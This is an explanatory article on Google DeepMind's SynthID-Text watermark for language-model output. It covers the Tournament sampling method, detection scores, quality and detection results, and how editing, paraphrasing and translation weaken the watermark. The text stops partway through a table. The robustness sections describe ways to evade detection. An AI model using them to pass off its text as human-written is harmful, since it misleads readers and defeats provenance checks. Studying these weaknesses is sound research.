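# SynthID-Text: Google DeepMind's 2024 Nature paper on watermarking AI-written text

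## The paper and the problem it addressed

SynthID-Text is a method for watermarking the output of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. It changes how the program picks its words so that anyone with a secret number, the watermarking key, can later test a passage for a statistical pattern that readers cannot see. Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature* on 23 October 2024. All 24 authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and they included the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis.

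Researchers had proposed text watermarks before, but according to the press summary from Nature Asia (2024), nobody had deployed them at scale because commercial systems have strict requirements for text quality and computational efficiency. Dathathri and colleagues' central claim is that SynthID-Text meets both requirements. They report that Google was already using it in Gemini and Gemini Advanced, for millions of users, after a live trial on about 20 million responses showed no measurable loss of quality. As far as they knew, this was the first generative text watermark used at that scale. A generative watermark is added while the model produces the text.

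### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that the vocabulary of OpenAI's models at the time had about 100,000 tokens. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

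Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". A model would almost never continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both natural, and the choice between them hardly matters to most readers. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30% and "windy" 20%. If it completes the sentence many times, about half the results will end in "grey".

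Developers can make these probabilities more or less even with a setting called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the three words move to about 66%, 24% and 11%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "grey" approaches 100%. Another common setting, top-*k*, discards all but the *k* most likely tokens. Dathathri and colleagues call the probabilities after all such adjustments the "LLM distribution", and their watermark acts on it.

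Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. The usual formula, Claude Shannon's, sums −p·log₂(p) over all tokens and gives a result in bits. The weather example has about 1.49 bits at temperature 1 and 1.23 bits at temperature 0.5. If one token is certain to come next, the entropy is zero. A watermark depends on entropy because it can only be placed in choices that could have gone another way. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives "What is the capital of France?" and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem as prompts that leave almost no room for a watermark. Larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, as Dathathri and colleagues note, and training on human feedback can narrow the choices further. Language models may therefore become harder to watermark as they improve.

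### Three ways to recognise AI text

The most direct way to find out whether a model produced a passage is for the provider to keep a record of everything the model generates and search it for matches. Dathathri and colleagues object that this takes scale and coordination, and that it raises privacy concerns because the provider has to store every interaction. Two years earlier, Aaronson had pointed out that it is hard to tell one person whether a text is in the database without risking revealing how other people have used the model. He also noted that a match on a list of the first hundred prime numbers proves nothing, because anyone asking for that list would get the same text. He still thought a database might be necessary in high-stakes cases involving law enforcement.

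Post hoc detectors are programs that guess from a text's statistics or style whether a machine wrote it, often after training on examples of human and machine writing. They need no record and no cooperation from the provider, so they have the widest reach and can in principle catch the output of any model. Dathathri and colleagues write that these detectors can take a lot of computing power, perform inconsistently, and do poorly on kinds of text unlike their training data. They also depend on machine and human writing being different. If that difference shrinks as models improve, developers must keep retraining the detectors.

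The most serious charge against detectors is that they may wrongly accuse some groups of people more often than others. Dathathri and colleagues cite *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays AI-generated. All seven wrongly flagged 18 of the essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were nearly perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The 18 essays that all seven flagged had lower perplexity, meaning that their wording was more predictable to a language model, which fits the explanation that detectors penalise a limited range of expression. The sample is small, though, and the two groups of writers differed in more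 than their first language.

That result also comes from tests of early 2023 detectors. Turnitin, a company that sells detection software to schools, later reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Newer commercial products produce far fewer false positives overall. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the detector Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, though it caught only 71% of the machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, when only the label "AI" counts as a positive. GPTZero's rate rises about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also count.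 False positives therefore seem a weaker argument against post hoc detection now than when the *Nature* paper came out, at least for the best products and the strictest labels. An average over web pages doesn't show how far the improvement extends to non-native writers.

Even an accurate AI detector gives the accused nothing to check its result against. A plagiarism checker can show the source a student copied, but an AI detector returns only a label and a score. A watermark test is easier to check, because whoever holds the key can recompute the pattern token by token and calculate how often text written without the key would show it by chance.

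Text watermarks can be edit-based, data-driven or generative. Edit-based methods alter finished text, for example by swapping synonyms or inserting unusual Unicode characters. Data-driven methods train the model to respond recognisably to certain trigger phrases, which helps an owner show that someone has misused the model but does little to identify its ordinary output. Both can leave noticeable traces in the text. Dathathri and colleagues chose generative watermarking because it gives close control over quality, adds little computation, and allows detection without access to the model.

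The authors acknowledge the limits of watermarking. A generative watermark covers only the providers that apply it, and there is no good way to impose one on open models, which anyone can download and run. Editing and paraphrasing weaken the pattern, and attackers may learn to imitate it, which researchers call spoofing. For text from providers that do not watermark, the authors recommend other approaches, including the post hoc detectors they criticise. Coordination among providers seems to be the main difficulty. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the researcher John Thickstun, co-author of another watermarking scheme, said that regulators have no way of knowing how much of the content on Facebook or X comes from AI. He said this would be much easier to determine if the top five providers all watermarked their output.

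### Two earlier watermarks

SynthID-Text builds on two schemes from 2022 and 2023, which Dathathri and colleagues also use as baselines. Both schemes replace or adjust the random draw that selects each token, using numbers that look random but that anyone with the key can reproduce.

Aaronson devised Gumbel sampling while on leave at OpenAI in 2022, and an engineer there, Hendrik Kirchner, built a working prototype. For every candidate token, the software computes a pseudorandom number *r* between 0 and 1 from the key and the last few tokens. It then picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where *p* is the token's probability. If "grey", "overcast" and "windy" from the weather example receive the numbers 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, their results are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.17, so the software picks "overcast". An unlikely token has a large exponent, which moves its result closer to zero, so it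 needs a very high *r* to be picked.

The exponent keeps each token's overall chance of being chosen the same. The quantity −ln(r)/p follows an exponential distribution with rate *p*, and when several such quantities are independent, the chance that a given token has the smallest is *p*. Averaged over the pseudorandom numbers, "grey" still comes up half the time. The name comes from an equivalent method, which adds noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability. The chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, however, and someone with the key can recompute those values and see that they are too high to be a coincidence. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. He expected the signal to survive small edits but conceded that paraphrasing with another AI would defeat it. OpenAI never deployed the scheme. In *Theory and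 AI Alignment*, a talk from late 2025, Aaronson calls the method in Gemini "extremely similar" to his own.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) at the University of Maryland proposed the other scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It uses the previous token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the lists are the same size and the model may only choose green tokens. Someone writing without knowledge of the lists would use green tokens about half the time, so the detector counts green tokens and measures how far the total exceeds half. Sixteen tokens, all of them green, are four standard deviations above the expected number, a threshold that unwatermarked text would reach about three times in 100,000. This hard rule works poorly when entropy is low. For example, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama",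 but the model cannot write the name if "Obama" is on the red list.

Their soft rule fixes this by favouring green tokens instead of banning red ones. Before the model turns its raw scores into probabilities, the software adds a constant, δ, to the score of each green token, which multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. With δ = 2, that factor is about 7.4. If "Obama" has a probability of 99.9% and is red while every alternative is green, the model still picks it 99.3% of the time. In a test on 200-token passages from a small open model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of the watermarked passages at the same threshold of four standard deviations. They missed mainly low-entropy passages, typically text that the model had memorised from human writers.

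The soft rule changes the model's probabilities, even when averaged over the random lists. Take two candidate tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, one on each list, and again let δ be 2. The more likely token rises to 98.5% when it is green and falls to 54.9% when it is red, an average of about 77%. Dathathri and colleagues therefore call this scheme distortionary and Gumbel sampling non-distortionary. Their own method can run in either mode, so they compare it with Gumbel sampling in the non-distortionary mode and with the soft version, which they call Soft Red List, in the distortionary mode. SynthID-Text uses this earlier work's method of deriving pseudorandom numbers but picks each token in a new way, through a knockout contest called Tournament sampling.

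### Launch, publication and open code

Google DeepMind introduced SynthID in 2023 as a family of watermarking tools. On 14 May 2024, it extended them to text in the Gemini app and website and to video from its Veo model, so Google's users were reading watermarked text months before the paper appeared. Google DeepMind had promised to release a research paper and open code that summer, and it published both together in October.

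The code comes in two forms. One, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text*, is a reference implementation for researchers reproducing the paper's results with two open models, Gemma and GPT-2. It contains the watermarking step, three of the scoring functions that measure the evidence for a watermark in a text, and the human ratings from the paper's controlled quality study. Anyone may reuse the software under the Apache 2.0 licence, but its developers warn against running it in a product. Its configuration is fixed, and its hash function, which scrambles the key and the preceding tokens into a number, is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure.

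The version meant for real products is part of Transformers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), a developer chooses 20 to 30 random integers as keys, switches the watermark on when generating text, and trains a detector on at least 10,000 examples, some watermarked and some not. The developer must keep the keys private because anyone who obtains them could copy the watermark.

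The released code does not include any provider's secret key, so a teacher cannot use it to find out whether an essay came from Gemini. A company can use it to watermark its own model's output and recognise that output later.

In an editorial about the work, *Nature*'s editors called it "an important step forwards" but said the technique was "in its infancy", the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported in October 2024. They thought a determined person could still remove a watermark comparatively easily and pass the text off as human, and they wanted the field to "grow up fast".

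## How the watermark is written and read

SynthID-Text has three parts: a generator that produces a seed for each step, a method called Tournament sampling that picks the token, and a scoring function that tests a finished text for the watermark. Most of the scheme's strengths and weaknesses result from Tournament sampling.

### Picking one token

Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and", with each word counting as one token. The software combines the last four tokens, "today was cold and", with the watermarking key and runs the result through a hash function. The output number is the seed, which anyone with the key can recompute later from the text alone.

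The software then computes a g-value for every candidate token in every layer of the tournament. It hashes the token, the layer's number and the seed to get 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dathathri and colleagues use 30 layers in their experiments, so "overcast" has a string of 30 zeros and ones and "grey" has another. Both strings change whenever the preceding four tokens change.

The software then runs a knockout tournament. With *m* layers, it draws 2^*m* candidates from the LLM distribution, and a likely token usually appears many times among them. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher g-value for layer 1 advances, with ties broken at random. The winners form new pairs and compete on their g-values for layer 2, and so on until one candidate is left, which the software outputs. An implausible word such as "sugary" rarely enters the tournament, because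 every candidate comes from the model's own distribution.

The smallest case has one layer, two competitors and two possible tokens, "overcast" with a probability of 0.6 and "grey" with 0.4. If only "overcast" has a g-value of 1, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey". The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which leaves 0.84 for "overcast". If only "grey" has a g-value of 1, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", so its chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the two g-values are equal, every match is a tie and the probabilities don't change.

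| g-value of "overcast" | g-value of "grey" | Chance that "overcast" wins | Chance that the winner has a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and the average probability of "overcast" is still 0.6. But in 62% of cases the winner has a 1, compared with 50% for a token picked without the key, and this surplus of 1s is the watermark.

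### Avoiding a billion draws

Nobody could run a 30-layer tournament literally, because it would need 2^30 candidates, more than a billion, for every token of output. The software can instead calculate what each layer does to the probabilities. With two competitors per match, a token *x* that enters a layer with probability p(x) leaves it with probability

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

where G is the probability-weighted mean g-value, which is simply the total probability of the tokens that have a 1. When only "overcast" has a 1, G is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, as before.

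The winners of layer 1 behave like fresh draws from the new distribution. The software can therefore apply the formula again with the g-values for layer 2, continue through all 30 layers, and then draw a single token. The paper's experiments keep only the model's 100 most likely tokens, so choosing each token takes 3,000 small updates.

The formula also shows why the average doesn't change. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* that g(x) and G both average one half over random seeds, so the factor in brackets averages exactly 1. The g-values of different layers are independent, so the same holds after any number of layers.

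### Reading the pattern back

To test a text, the detector recomputes the seed at each position from the key and the preceding four tokens. It then computes the g-values of the token that actually appears there. The simplest scoring function, the mean score, averages these values over all *T* tokens and *m* layers:

Score = (1/mT) × the sum of all the g-values

Text written without the key should score about 0.5. A detector without the prompt must skip the first four tokens because it cannot rebuild their seeds.

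The average g-value of watermarked text rises further above 0.5 the more often two draws from the model differ. If both draws are the same token, the winner's g-value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5. If the tokens differ, the winner's g-value is 1 unless both have a 0, so it averages 0.75. Let C be the chance that two draws are the same token, which equals the sum of the squared token probabilities. The winner's expected g-value in one layer is then 0.5 + (1 − C)/4. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) both give this result in equivalent forms. In the example, C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the expected g-value is 0.62.

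Now suppose the model is nearly certain and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. C is 0.98, and the expected g-value is about 0.505. In unwatermarked text, a single g-value has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average of 200 g-values has a standard deviation of about 0.035. Over 200 tokens, the watermark raises the score about 3.4 standard deviations above chance in the first case but only 0.14 in the second, which is too small to detect.

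Longer text makes the watermark easier to detect, but the signal grows only with the square root of the length. If the threshold is set so that 1% of unwatermarked texts would exceed it, the average text with a one-layer watermark needs about 94 tokens to reach it in the first case and about 55,000 in the second. Detection therefore depends on both length and entropy.

Dathathri and colleagues propose several other scores. A weighted mean gives some layers more influence than others, and "frequentist" versions of both means produce a p-value, the chance that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. Their main experiments use a Bayesian score, which is trained on watermarked and unwatermarked text and gives the probability that a text is watermarked.

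The Bayesian score is based on an estimate of how informative each g-value is. *MirrorMark* (2026), a paper on a related watermark, describes the score's learned part as a logistic regression. For each token and layer, the regression uses the g-values from earlier layers to estimate the chance that two different tokens met. If that chance is 48%, as in the first example, a g-value of 1 is 1.24 times as likely in watermarked text as in ordinary text, and a 0 is 0.76 times as likely. If the chance is only 2%, the ratios are about 1.01 and 0.99, so the g-value hardly affects the score.

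There is no simple formula for how this score behaves on human writing, so an operator has to set the threshold by testing the score on human texts. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparison for that reason. *TextSeal* (2026), which tests SynthID-Text as a baseline, also avoids the Bayesian detector and uses a weighted mean.

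### Why later layers add less

Each extra layer adds evidence without lengthening the text, because it gives every token another g-value. It also makes the distribution more lopsided. In the two-word example, one layer raises the average chance that two draws are the same word from 0.52 to about 0.58, so fewer of the second layer's matches are between different words. The winner's expected g-value therefore falls from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.606 in the second and 0.594 in the third.

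The supplement to the *Nature* paper proves that this happens with every distribution in which more than one token is possible, a result that Feng and colleagues restate. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a non-distortionary watermark never increases the expected entropy of the distribution it acts on. This is because the original distribution is an average of the watermarked ones, and an average of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

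He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* that the evidence a non-distortionary watermark puts into a token cannot exceed the entropy of the model's distribution at that step. Gumbel sampling reaches this limit, and Tournament sampling approaches it as the number of layers grows. In the 0.6 and 0.4 case, the limit is 0.97 bits per token, so an ideal detector that had the model's true probabilities could reach a p-value of 1% in roughly seven tokens. In the 0.99 and 0.01 case, it would need about 80. Real detectors do not have those probabilities and need far more text.

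The effect of adding layers depends on the score. Omidi and colleagues treat the score as normally distributed, which is a fair approximation for texts of moderate length. They prove that under the mean score, detection improves at first and then declines. With enough layers, the true-positive rate falls to the false-positive rate, and the detector does no better than chance. This happens because the mean score gives every layer equal weight, including layers where the tournament has already settled on one token and the g-values are only noise. A new layer helps only if its expected g-value exceeds 0.5 by more than about half the average excess of the earlier layers.

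Under the Bayesian score, by contrast, detection never declines as layers are added. It levels off once the entropy has run out, because training removes the late layers' influence on the score. That seems a good reason to prefer the Bayesian score, provided the training texts resemble the texts being tested. Omidi and colleagues also prove that, under the mean score, an even split between zeros and ones works best for two-valued g-values, because any other split produces more ties.

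Thirty layers is therefore a reasonable setting, but not always the best one. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) adapts the method to hide a whole message in the text instead of a yes-or-no mark, and detection of this variant peaked at around 100 layers. Chen and colleagues keep 30 layers but weaken each one, mixing 80% of the watermarked distribution with 20% of the one that entered the layer. This leaves more entropy for later layers. In 150-token texts from the open model Mistral 7B, it raised detection from 73.1% to 78.8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their detector weighs all layers equally, so the gain might be smaller with a Bayesian score.

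### What "non-distortionary" promises

In the worked example, "overcast" kept its probability of 0.6 on average. Dathathri and colleagues call this single-token non-distortion, meaning that each token's chance of being chosen, averaged over random seeds, equals its probability in the LLM distribution. It is the weakest level of non-distortion they define, and Tournament sampling satisfies it whenever each match has exactly two competitors.

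The watermark can still reduce the quality of a whole response. If the same four tokens come up twice, the software computes the same seed and g-values, so it favors the same tokens both times. Earlier research had shown that this kind of repeated bias can damage the text, for instance by trapping the model in a loop.

The remedy is repeated context masking, which comes from earlier work. The software keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used for watermarking. When one of them recurs, it draws the next token normally, without a tournament. If it keeps the list for the length of one response, the scheme is single-sequence non-distortionary, which means that, averaged over random keys, the chance of any particular response to a prompt is the same as without the watermark. If the list covers the last *K* responses, the guarantee extends to any series of *K* responses. Longer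 lists take more memory and leave more tokens without a watermark. Most of the paper's experiments use *K* = 1, the configuration it calls non-distortionary SynthID-Text.

With *K* = 1, responses to the same prompt vary somewhat less. Two people who type the same prompt start from the same context, so the software uses the same seed for both and tilts both responses towards the same words. In the two-word example, two unwatermarked responses would agree on the next word 52% of the time. With a shared seed, they agree about 58% of the time after one layer and 62% after two. These coincidence probabilities also weaken the later layers, so the same process strengthens the watermark and reduces variety.

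Gumbel sampling always picks the same token for a given key and context. *MirrorMark* notes that Tournament sampling keeps more variety because it remains partly random. As layers are added, it too approaches a fixed choice. The guarantee also averages over keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time, and that key may always favour "overcast" after a particular opening.

A developer who cares more about detection than quality can put more than two competitors in each match. With three competitors in the one-layer example, the winner's expected g-value rises from 0.62 to 0.68. Over 200 tokens, that puts the average g-value about 5.1 standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text, instead of 3.4. But the average probability of "overcast" falls from 0.6 to 0.588, because the tournament now slightly favours the less likely word. Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary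 configuration.

### Speed

The tournament adds very little time. Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model running on four of the company's AI chips, took 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-layer tournament, an increase of 0.57%. This adds 44 milliseconds to a 500-token answer. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and Soft Red List 0.28%. The extra work does not grow with the size of the model, so the percentage should be smaller for larger models.

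Speculative sampling, which many providers use to speed up generation, causes more trouble. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all at once. Suppose the draft model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.8 and "grey" 0.2, while the target model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The software always accepts a drafted "grey" but accepts a drafted "overcast" only three times in four, and outputs "grey" when it rejects "overcast". The output then matches the target model's probabilities exactly. The more drafted tokens the software accepts, the more time it saves.

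Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to add a watermark to this process. Their high-detectability method keeps the watermark at full strength but may reject more drafts, which slows generation. Their fast method watermarks the drafts and the replacements separately and doesn't change the acceptance test. In theory, the acceptance rate then stays the same for any watermark with single-token non-distortion. When Gemma 2B-IT drafted three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B-IT, the acceptance rates were very similar with and without the watermark.

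The fast method loses some evidence because the detector cannot determine whether a token came from the draft or was a replacement. Each token therefore has two possible sets of g-values, only one of which carries the pattern. The original detector scores both and takes a weighted average, which dilutes the signal.

To fix this, the 2026 paper by He and colleagues proposes deriving the accept-or-reject decision from the key as well, so that the detector can recompute the random number behind it. That number is a useful but inconclusive clue to where the token came from, because the detector lacks the two models' probabilities. A small neural network learns to use it to choose the more likely set. In tests with 30 layers, detection improved and generation stayed just as fast. By 200 tokens, detection was close to that of an ideal detector that always chose the right set.

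## What the tests found about quality, detection and edited text

### Quality

The best evidence that users don't notice the watermark comes from a test on the live Gemini service. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

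Both rates are shares of the feedback received, not of all 20 million responses. If, for example, 1% of responses drew a click and 80% of the clicks were thumbs-up, each version would have about 100,000 ratings, enough to rule out a change of more than about a third of a percentage point in the thumbs-up rate. That would be a sensitive test of whether people like individual responses, but it would not detect the loss of variety between responses, because a user who sees one answer has nothing to compare it with.

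In a smaller controlled study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT side by side. The 3,000 questions came from ELI5, a collection of English questions that need answers several sentences long. Raters showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality, whether or not the analysis counted ties. The watermark also made no significant difference to perplexity or scores on automated benchmarks.

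A weak test can miss a real difference. To address this, researchers at Meta tested whether any difference made by their own watermark, *TextSeal*, was smaller than five percentage points. TextSeal builds on Gumbel sampling and has the same single-token guarantee as SynthID-Text. Of 6,000 comparisons in five languages, 79% were ties, and the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.6 points against the watermark to 1.4 points in its favour, within the five-point limit. This supports SynthID-Text only indirectly, because the two methods pick tokens differently.

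The Meta team also ran a more direct check, in which an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters solved 5,000 maths problems under each of several watermarks. They then filtered out solutions that were wrong, incomplete or repetitive, and problems that were too easy. The filter kept 48.2% of the solutions with SynthID-Text and 48.0% with no watermark. It kept only 39.8% with Gumbel sampling, perhaps because a fixed choice of token can trap a model in a loop.

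### Detection in the original tests

Dathathri and colleagues measured detection on the open models Gemma 2B-IT, Gemma 7B-IT and Mistral 7B-IT. In the non-distortionary tests, the models answered 10,000 ELI5 questions at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and human answers to 10,000 questions served as the unwatermarked texts. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the human answers scored above it, then counted how many watermarked answers scored above it. They cut texts to fixed lengths so that length could not favour one method. Every watermark used the same four-token window and the same masking of repeated contexts, so the comparison isolates how each method picks tokens.

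Non-distortionary SynthID-Text had a higher detection rate than Gumbel sampling on texts of the same length, and the gap was larger at lower temperatures. Distortionary SynthID-Text had substantially higher detection rates than Soft Red List for the same effect on perplexity, in a test on 200-token texts from Gemma 7B-IT at a temperature of 0.7. SynthID-Text also performed consistently across languages, whereas a post hoc detector did poorly on languages missing from its training data.

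The design is better for comparing methods than for predicting performance in use. The researchers trained and tested the Bayesian score on answers to the same kind of question, but an operator may have to test a cover letter or a legal brief. The sample size also limits how strict a threshold the researchers could check. Of 10,000 human answers, 100 lie above the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, but only one would lie above the threshold for a 0.01% rate.

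An operator can also let the detector abstain when the evidence is unclear. Suppose watermarked texts score on average three standard deviations above human ones, with the same spread. A single threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch 75% of the watermarked texts and label the other 25% as unwatermarked. If the operator adds a second, lower threshold and the detector abstains between the two, it can label only 5% of watermarked texts as unwatermarked, while abstaining on 20% of them and about 8% of human texts. Dathathri and colleagues aimed for a 95% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate among the texts that received a verdict, and measured how many received none.

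### Results from other groups

The *Nature* article presents its detection results as curves, so the most useful source for exact rates by length and temperature is the 2025 comparison of statistical tests by He and colleagues. They had OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1-8B continue passages of web text, and set the false-positive rate at 1%. The table shows detection rates, calculated from their miss rates and averaged over the three models. "Usual score" is the better of the existing scores for each watermark, and "best alternative" is the best of eight classical tests that compare the whole spread of values with the spread expected in human text.

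| Temperature | Tokens | SynthID-Text, usual score | SynthID-Text, best alternative | Gumbel, usual score | Gumbel, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 200 | 97.2% | 97.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 400 | 97.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 200 | 41.2% | 63.6% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 55.6% | 89.6% | 84.9% | 97.1% |

At a temperature of 0.7, both watermarks work well on a passage of 200 tokens. At 0.3, the usual score misses more than half of the SynthID-Text passages of that length. The best alternative tests detect many of the missed passages, although choosing the best of eight tests after seeing the results slightly overstates their performance. Much of their advantage at low temperature comes from repetition. Models repeat themselves more at low temperatures, the repeated text produces repeated values, and the classical tests detect the resulting distortion.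 When the researchers removed the repeats, these tests did about as well as the usual scores. The tests would probably help less with a chatbot that seldom repeats itself.

This ranking reverses the one in *Nature*, and the gap is widest at low temperature, where Dathathri and colleagues found that their method had the greatest advantage. The most likely reason is the detector, since He and colleagues left out the Bayesian score. They also used g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of values of either 0 or 1.

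Meta's researchers also rank SynthID-Text below TextSeal. In *TextSeal*, they tested 400-token answers from Qwen 3.5-27B, a much larger model than those in the *Nature* tests, and varied SynthID-Text from 2 to 20 layers. TextSeal left stronger evidence at any given level of variety between responses. The researchers too left out the Bayesian score, partly because they consider it too dependent on its training texts. TextSeal's strength comes partly from its detector, which uses a second language model to estimate the entropy at each token and gives more weight to tokens with higher entropy. Using a small model for this lowered the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million.

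An earlier Meta study, *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025), tested watermarks added when a model rewrites an existing document. It applied several watermarks to passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Gumbel sampling gave the best balance of quality and detection, followed by the newer MorphMark scheme and SynthID-Text. SynthID-Text improved when the software searched through several candidate continuations. Gumbel sampling does not benefit from this search because its choice is fixed. The fixed choice matters little for a document rewritten once, but it is a drawback in a chatbot whose users expect a new answer when they ask again.

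The two Meta papers aren't independent of each other, because they share lead researchers, who were developing a competitor to SynthID-Text. Still, their results and those of He and colleagues suggest that SynthID-Text is easier to detect than Gumbel sampling only with a trained detector and test texts that resemble the training texts. The evidence for SynthID-Text's variety is stronger.

Fernandez and colleagues also found that the choice of key can affect false positives. Some phrases are common in human writing, and a particular key may happen to give them high or low values, which makes the calculated p-values inaccurate. They tried 50 keys for each set-up, kept the one with the most reliable results on unwatermarked text, and checked their choices on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. A provider would be wise to screen its key in a similar way.

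### Larger and newer models

Nobody appears to have published detection rates for SynthID-Text on a current frontier model. The live Gemini experiment measured user feedback, and the detection results in the *Nature* article come from open models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders cannot easily measure detection rates for Claude because Anthropic limits access to its detection tool and, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, has not disclosed its settings.

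Evidence from open models suggests that the signal will often be weaker. Fernandez and colleagues had Llama models rewrite short computer programs with a Gumbel watermark, then tested for the watermark in the programs that still worked. At a temperature of 1.4 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected it in 29% of working programs from the 8-billion-parameter model and, to the nearest percent, none from the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's watermark was harder to detect because the model was more certain of each token. Code is especially hard to watermark, but the problem also appeared in prose. Gemma 3, a later generation of the Google models tested in *Nature*, almost never produced a strong watermark at any model size because its outputs had so little entropy, a limit that also applies to tournament sampling.

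Longer text can make up for a weaker watermark signal. In the maths experiment with the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average solution watermarked with SynthID-Text had a p-value of around 10^−14. Those solutions were long chains of working, but people usually copy the much shorter final answer. Using TextSeal, the Meta team tested answers averaging about 150 tokens from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and detected 63.3% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That result may be the closest public guide to what a provider should expect from ordinary answers. Anthropic warns that its own watermark may fail on short or factual passages, as Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*.

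### Edited, mixed and translated text

Because the detector rebuilds each seed from the four preceding tokens, changing one token can alter the g-values at five positions. If edits fall at random on 10% of the tokens, about 59% of positions keep their original values. At 20%, only 33% do. The watermark can still be detected after such losses if the text is long and has high entropy. In tests by He and colleagues at a temperature of 1.0, the usual score still detected 94.5% of 300-token texts after the researchers selected 20% of the words for synonym replacement, and 94.0% of 250-token texts after they deleted 20% of the words.

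When Google DeepMind launched the text watermark, it said that the watermark performs well after cropping, small changes of wording and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes tests of edits and paraphrasing. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich cite its finding that paraphrasing reduced the area under the curve (AUC) to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens. AUC is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The researchers object that AUC averages over all thresholds, while an operator needs to know what happens at a very low false-positive rate. They also note that the experiment did not check the quality of the paraphrases.

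Han, Li and colleagues (2025) give the fullest set of before-and-after figures in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*. They used a small model, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, to write 200 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each and compared them with 200 human texts. They also built a variant called SynGuard, which adds a second signal tied to the meaning of the preceding text. The results below are F1 scores, which combine the share of watermarked texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were watermarked.

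| Change to the text | SynthID-Text: F1 | SynthID-Text: false positives | SynGuard: F1 | SynGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
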